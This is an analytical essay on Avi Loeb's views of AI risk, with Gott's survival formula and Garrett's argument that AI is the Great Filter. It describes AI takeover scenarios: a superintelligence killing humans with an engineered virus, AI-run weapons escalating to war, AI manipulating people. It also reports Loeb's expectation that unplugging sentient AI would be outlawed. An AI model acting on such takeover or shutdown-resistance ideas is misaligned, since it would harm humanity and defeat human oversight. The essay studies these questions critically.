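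Most recently, in 2026, Loeb wrote on his blog that some people around him were losing their cognitive abilities because they used chatbots too much, according to Wilkins in *Harvard Professor Says AI Users Are Losing Cognitive Abilities*. He compared this to the muscle people lose when they ride everywhere instead of walking. He added that the only reliable way to test students now is to put them in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals. He had already told Rogan about students who handed in work with references AI had made up, and said he was worried because "the young people are not reading".

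Besides these anecdotes, Wilkins cites a 2025 study by the Swiss researcher Michael Gerlich, who linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. But Gerlich relied on surveys and interviews, and the link may exist because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Rogan suggested that people were getting lazier rather than less intelligent, which would be easier to reverse.

Bad homework is far removed from the end of a civilization, but Loeb's definition of intelligence may connect them. He told Perry in 2021 that intelligence is cooperation on the basis of shared evidence, and he thinks survival depends on it. If people stop reading and let machines mislead them, they will be worse at noticing a danger and agreeing what to do. AI would then weaken our defenses against every other danger on his lists, though this would be gradual and hard to separate from the other reasons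 people fail to cooperate.

### What he would do about it

Loeb would govern advanced AI much as the law governs people. In his alignment essay, he proposes rewarding systems that contribute to society and retraining those that do harm. An AI that developed abilities beyond those its manufacturer gave it would become responsible for its own actions, as children do when they grow up.

Retraining is a form of control, and Loeb also wants alignment research to provide guidance, so he is closer to the researchers he criticizes than his talk of enslavement suggests. His rule about responsibility would be hard to apply. A language model's abilities emerge from training, often to its developers' surprise, so a company could escape blame for almost anything by saying that its product had outgrown it. Punishment also works only on someone who wants to avoid it and is too weak to defy the court, and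 a superintelligence might meet neither condition.

He discussed further measures with Sanjay Puri, who hosts a podcast on AI regulation. The show's summary, Regulating AI's *Envisioning a Harmonious Future Between AI and Humanity with Avi Loeb*, lists his concern about AI's unpredictability and its power to deepen social divisions. It also lists three remedies:

- training AI on data that reflects the values we want it to have
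- deciding who is responsible for what an AI does
- international treaties on its use in national security and warfare

Better training data is the most direct answer to Loeb's fear of manipulation, and he had already written an essay called "Training AI on Desired Content" in May 2023. A system that learned mostly from honest and considerate writing might be less likely to deceive. But somebody has to choose the values, and a government or company that wanted to manipulate people could choose its own, even if other developers trained their systems carefully.

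The treaties are hard to reconcile with his case against a pause in AI development. In the alignment essay he argues that restrictions would fail because AI is cheap to develop and profitable to use, and because governments would keep developing it in secret. He says nuclear weapons were different because they required materials that only a state could obtain. If governments would secretly break a ban on training AI, they might well break a treaty on military AI too. Loeb may also be too pessimistic about restrictions. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track, though less easily than uranium.

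Loeb has not settled how much power people should keep. In the alignment essay, he asks scholars in the humanities to design a legal framework that treats AI systems as "equal partners in human society". Yet in an article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Actually a Form of ‘Alien Intelligence,’ Harvard Professor Claims*, he says it will be "essential for us as a species to maintain superiority". The same article reports his conviction that AI will soon surpass the human brain. Humans can't be both equal and superior to AI, and superiority would be difficult to keep over something more capable than they are.

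### What AI does to "a few centuries"

In his 2023 essay on survival, Loeb still doubts that our technological civilization will last more than a few centuries. He gave the same figure in 2021, before he included AI in his lists of dangers. Gott's formula doesn't take causes into account, so AI adds another way for the technological era to end without changing his estimate of when.

The formula's estimate of risk can fall even as the danger rises. For a century-old era, the chance of ending within ten years is 10/110, or about 9%. If the era reaches 200 years, the chance for the next ten falls to 10/210, or less than 5%, no matter how dangerous its AI has become. Loeb's argument from exponential growth, by contrast, implies that risk increases with technology. By Caves's reasoning, anyone with a definite view of when AI might become dangerous should use that view instead of the formula.

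Loeb ends his 2021 essay with the hope that the inspiration of looking at the stars will carry humanity "well beyond the statistical forecast", and he says there that science can extend our species' life span. If AI damages people's ability to reason, as he now fears, it will also damage the science he is counting on to help humanity outlast the forecast.

None of these essays and interviews gives a probability for an AI catastrophe, but some people who work on AI do. A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The similarity to the 9% from Gott's formula is a coincidence, and Loeb has not compared the two. The 9% covers every way the technological era might end, including many that would leave billions of people alive, and is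 calculated without using anything known about AI. The researcher was judging the chance that one particular cause would lead to a much worse result.

If the risk stayed the same, the higher figure would make survival much less likely than Loeb forecasts. With a 10% chance of extinction in every decade, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving one century and a 4% chance of surviving three. Gott's formula gives the technological era a 50% chance of lasting one more century and a 25% chance of lasting three. But there is no particular reason to expect the risk to stay constant. It could fall as people learned to make AI safe, or rise as the systems became more powerful.

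The two figures could also differ in a way that matters for Loeb's larger argument, because an AI that killed everyone but kept industry running would end humanity but not the technological era.

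## AI as what outlives its makers, and whether it could be the Great Filter

Loeb welcomed the idea of machines that outlast humanity well before he listed AI as a danger to it. In his October 2021 Scientific American essay, *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that AI systems will supersede natural intelligence and could roam space for longer than the stars last. He suggested that we might transfer our consciousness to AI avatars, which would pursue our goals across the universe "as if they were our children," and he saw no reason to be nostalgic about our present form.

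In the same essay he writes that if we destroy ourselves, we will be remembered in the cosmos only if we have already launched something durable, and AI could be part of what remains. On the Future of Life Institute podcast that summer, he said that equipment run by AI might keep working for billions of years after its makers had died out. In a sponsored article about another podcast, the news agency JTA reported that he would be eager to download his mind into an "avatar astronaut". He also expected sentient AI systems to form their own communities, and governments to make it illegal to unplug them.

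The comparison with children assumes that the machines would share our goals. Loeb gives a reason to doubt this in *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?*, written for The Debrief around 2024. He argues that AI differs so much from the human brain that trying to align it with people might in the long run be like "putting lipstick on a pig." In that case our machines could outlive us without preserving anything we cared about. The 2021 essay contains only a brief warning that AI might outsmart us within decades and that we will then need to be careful.

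### Machines sent by others

Other civilizations may have built such machines long ago. In *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe* (Scientific American, July 2021), Loeb argues that we are more likely to meet alien technology than living aliens, because evolution did not prepare bodies for interstellar travel. He pictures AI systems with 3D printers that hibernate on the way, recharge in starlight and copy themselves on the planets they reach. The systems that multiply fastest and repair themselves best would come to dominate the galaxy, so we would tend to meet those, whatever their morals.

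Loeb recommends studying what data a probe collects and how it reacts to us, coordinating any response through a body such as the United Nations, and using our own AI to interpret the visitor's. But he ends the essay by comparing the encounter to a gunfight, in which the first to draw might survive. By May 2026 he sounded more cautious. According to IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Involving Advanced AI Could Trigger A Global Financial Collapse*, he wrote on his blog that an irresponsible military response to an alien device could have "a devastating effect on all of us". He thought that just discovering a more advanced technology could shake financial markets, and he still wanted to check that our visitor was "not a serial killer".

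Loeb has also offered AI probes as an answer to Fermi's question. The Debrief's *Could the Hidden Answer to Fermi's Paradox Be Stealth AI Probes?* probably dates from late April 2025, because in it he mentions an upcoming congressional briefing on May 1. He argues that dead equipment would rarely reach us, since one impact on Earth per decade would require about ten quadrillion drifting objects per star. Working probes could aim for Earth, but if they used AI and stealth technologies "beyond our imagination", we might mistake them for odd comets or record them as unexplained sightings.

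The essay also raises the grimmer possibility that interstellar predators silenced the civilizations that broadcast too loudly. Our radio signals have reached only about ten thousand stars, and Loeb thinks a response could take millions of years. Al-Sibai, in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"*, describes a 2023 paper that similarly warns that signaling our existence to an alien AI "may not be in our best interest." Such a predator could explain why its victims are silent, but its makers would have had to get past any earlier filter.

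### The argument that AI is the Great Filter

In most of these essays, AI is what survives a civilization's collapse. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, has made the fullest case that it causes the collapse. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that other civilizations arise in the galaxy and develop AI early, as we have. For AI to be the Great Filter, four things must then be true:

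1. Civilizations build superintelligence before they settle other worlds.
2. It ends those civilizations.
3. It does not itself spread visibly through space.
4. This happens almost every time.

Garrett estimates that a typical civilization communicates for only 100 to 200 years. He combines this with an optimistic version of the Drake equation, in which a new civilization appears in the galaxy about once a century. If each one lasts L years, the number transmitting at any moment is:

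**N ≈ 0.01 × L**

That gives one or two civilizations, which our telescopes could easily miss. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, he shortened the lifespan to less than 100 years. He based this on Earth alone, counting from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between stars, to 2040, his guess for when superintelligence will arrive.

The silence is consistent with Garrett's estimate of how long civilizations last, but also with much longer lifespans. As he notes, biologists often consider life and intelligence far less likely to develop than astronomers do. If the combined odds were 100,000 times lower than his, civilizations could last a million years each and the galaxy would still usually have none transmitting.

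### Superintelligence before settlement

Garrett supports the first premise by comparing AI with space settlement. AI is mainly a computing problem and can improve very quickly, whereas settlers in space face radiation, limited energy and a hostile environment. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement might take centuries.

Loeb's writing mostly supports this order, since he thinks machines are better suited to space than people are. He titled an April 2026 essay "Lets Send AI Astronauts, Not Humans, to the Moon". However, he expects AI's exponential growth to level off within a decade or two because the electricity supply is limited. That would weaken the premise if it happened before AI overtook us, but he has also predicted that AI will overtake us.

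Garrett hopes that spreading to several planets would protect a civilization, because a disaster on one would spare the rest. The civilization could also test advanced AI in isolation at separate outposts. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that superintelligent machines would reach a colony before the colonists, since they can withstand greater acceleration. Settling other worlds first might therefore offer less protection than Garrett hopes.

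### How AI would end a civilization

Garrett describes two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, competing groups put AI in charge of weapons, its rapid decisions escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys people and AI together. This could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the second, a superintelligence decides that humans use too much energy and space, and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

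Loeb's fear that AI will manipulate people into destructive behavior is closer to the first. The second is the opposite of the peaceful succession he imagined in 2021, though it could also leave a world run by machines. Another reader of Centauri Dreams saw no reason for a superintelligence to attack its makers and thought it more likely to stop them from destroying themselves.

Even if AI did kill its makers, that would not be enough to explain the silence, because the machines might carry on without them.

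### The problem of surviving machines

Centauri Dreams responds to Garrett that a limit of 100 to 200 years might apply to biological civilizations, but the machines that replaced them could explore their own planetary system and then other stars. We should be able to see signs of that activity, but we don't. One reader found it illogical that a superintelligence would help people develop space travel but never explore for itself. Another asked what a single surviving AI would mean for the galaxy over very long periods.

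AI that outlives its makers could spread throughout the galaxy. Probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could do so in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Loeb also thinks a single civilization could fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes, and he expects AI to run them. Humans cannot yet build such a probe, but under the third premise no civilization ever does, or at least none whose machines we would notice.

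Garrett concedes that a civilization of machines would be especially well suited to space travel. Because astronomers see no civilizations spanning many stars, he infers that they must be very rare or nonexistent, and that something stops them within a few centuries. That may be true, but he set out to explain their absence with AI, so he cannot also use that absence as evidence that AI dies with its makers.

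He has a better reply in the article for The Conversation. If nations hand power to autonomous AI systems that compete with one another, the fighting could destroy the whole civilization, "including the AI systems themselves." This would satisfy both the second and third premises. The engineered virus kills the people but spares the AI, so only the war would stop expansion. The war would have to happen before any machines could maintain themselves away from the planet, and it would have to leave no survivors able to rebuild and try again.

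A surviving AI might also choose to stay at home. The astronomer Sergey Popov suggested in 2026 that civilizations will leave their largest decisions to AI, which may see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, thinks a rational AI would have good reasons to expand, such as scientific observation and keeping copies of a civilization's life and knowledge in case of disaster. He expects it to expand quietly, sending small probes instead of building an empire.

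Ivliev's estimates suggest that interstellar probes would take little energy to launch. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for ten thousand years would cover the ten thousand or so stars within 100 light-years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

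Ivliev argues that quiet expansion does not save the third premise, because even one old civilization of this kind within reach should have left something in or near the solar system. Since nobody has found anything, he infers that such civilizations probably never arose in our part of the galaxy. The filter would then come before a civilization's machines can run and extend an industry in space by themselves. AI could still be the filter, but only if it destroyed both its makers and their machines before that point, as in Garrett's war.

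Ivliev's inference assumes that we would have noticed the probes. Loeb points out that our biggest telescopes cannot detect sunlight reflected from a meter-sized probe until it comes within about one Earth diameter. A ten-kilogram device could be almost anywhere in the solar system without our knowing. We can therefore conclude less from finding no trace of an expansion if it would be hard to detect.

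This helps Loeb's explanation, because small probes would not need exotic stealth technology. But small size would not hide an AI that surrounded stars with solar collectors or rebuilt galaxies, so the explanation also requires every AI that spread to avoid conspicuous projects. Loeb's argument about natural selection makes such restraint unlikely, unless predators remove the conspicuous AIs. In *Silent cosmic rulers*, Vinding (2024) also explores the possibility of aliens who expand widely but quietly.

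If Loeb or Vinding is right, AI is not the Great Filter, because alien civilizations, or at least their machines, have already spread through the galaxy without our noticing.

### Two meanings of "Great Filter"

Loeb and Hanson use the term "Great Filter" differently. On the podcast, Loeb explained it as a "narrow window of opportunity for us to communicate" with other civilizations before they die. Hanson means whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads visibly through space.

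| What happens to a civilization | Filtered in Loeb's sense? | Filtered in Hanson's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| It soon dies, and its machines die with it | Yes | Yes |
| It soon dies, but its self-replicating probes spread visibly | Yes | No |
| It stays at home and transmits for millions of years | No | Yes |

Loeb described the second case moments after naming self-destruction as the most likely filter. The makers of the probes might die soon after launching them, ending any chance of a conversation, but their civilization would already have passed Hanson's test. If the probes hid themselves, the civilization would have spread without becoming visible, and Hanson's definition would no longer fit.

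Garrett's argument involves both meanings. He estimates that civilizations transmit for 100 to 200 years, which can explain why we hear no radio signals. To explain why no civilization has visibly taken over the galaxy, he also has to show that the machines civilizations build stop.

AI could therefore be a Great Filter in Loeb's sense much more easily than in Hanson's. It would only have to make most civilizations fall silent soon after they learned to transmit, even if the AI itself survived without broadcasting. A few long-lived exceptions would barely weaken this explanation, since we could easily miss their signals, whereas in Hanson's sense a single exception could fill the sky.

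### Almost every time

By Garrett's own numbers, the fourth premise is demanding. If one new civilization arose per century, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million in ten billion years. For none of them to spread, AI would have to destroy both itself and its makers in nearly every case.

Garrett expects the pattern to be universal because AI advances faster than anything before it, so every civilization will probably misjudge its effects. Centauri Dreams objects that calling this "probable" depends heavily on our own outlook. Aliens might develop AI more slowly, have no rival states, or build a space industry before they build thinking machines. Loeb hopes that humanity will turn out to be an outlier, and if that is possible, other civilizations could be outliers too.

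The Great Filter doesn't have to be a single danger, however. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that advanced life may be rare because it has to survive many different hazards. If a civilization faced eight independent dangers, one of which could be AI, and each stopped nine out of ten civilizations, only one in 100 million would survive them all.
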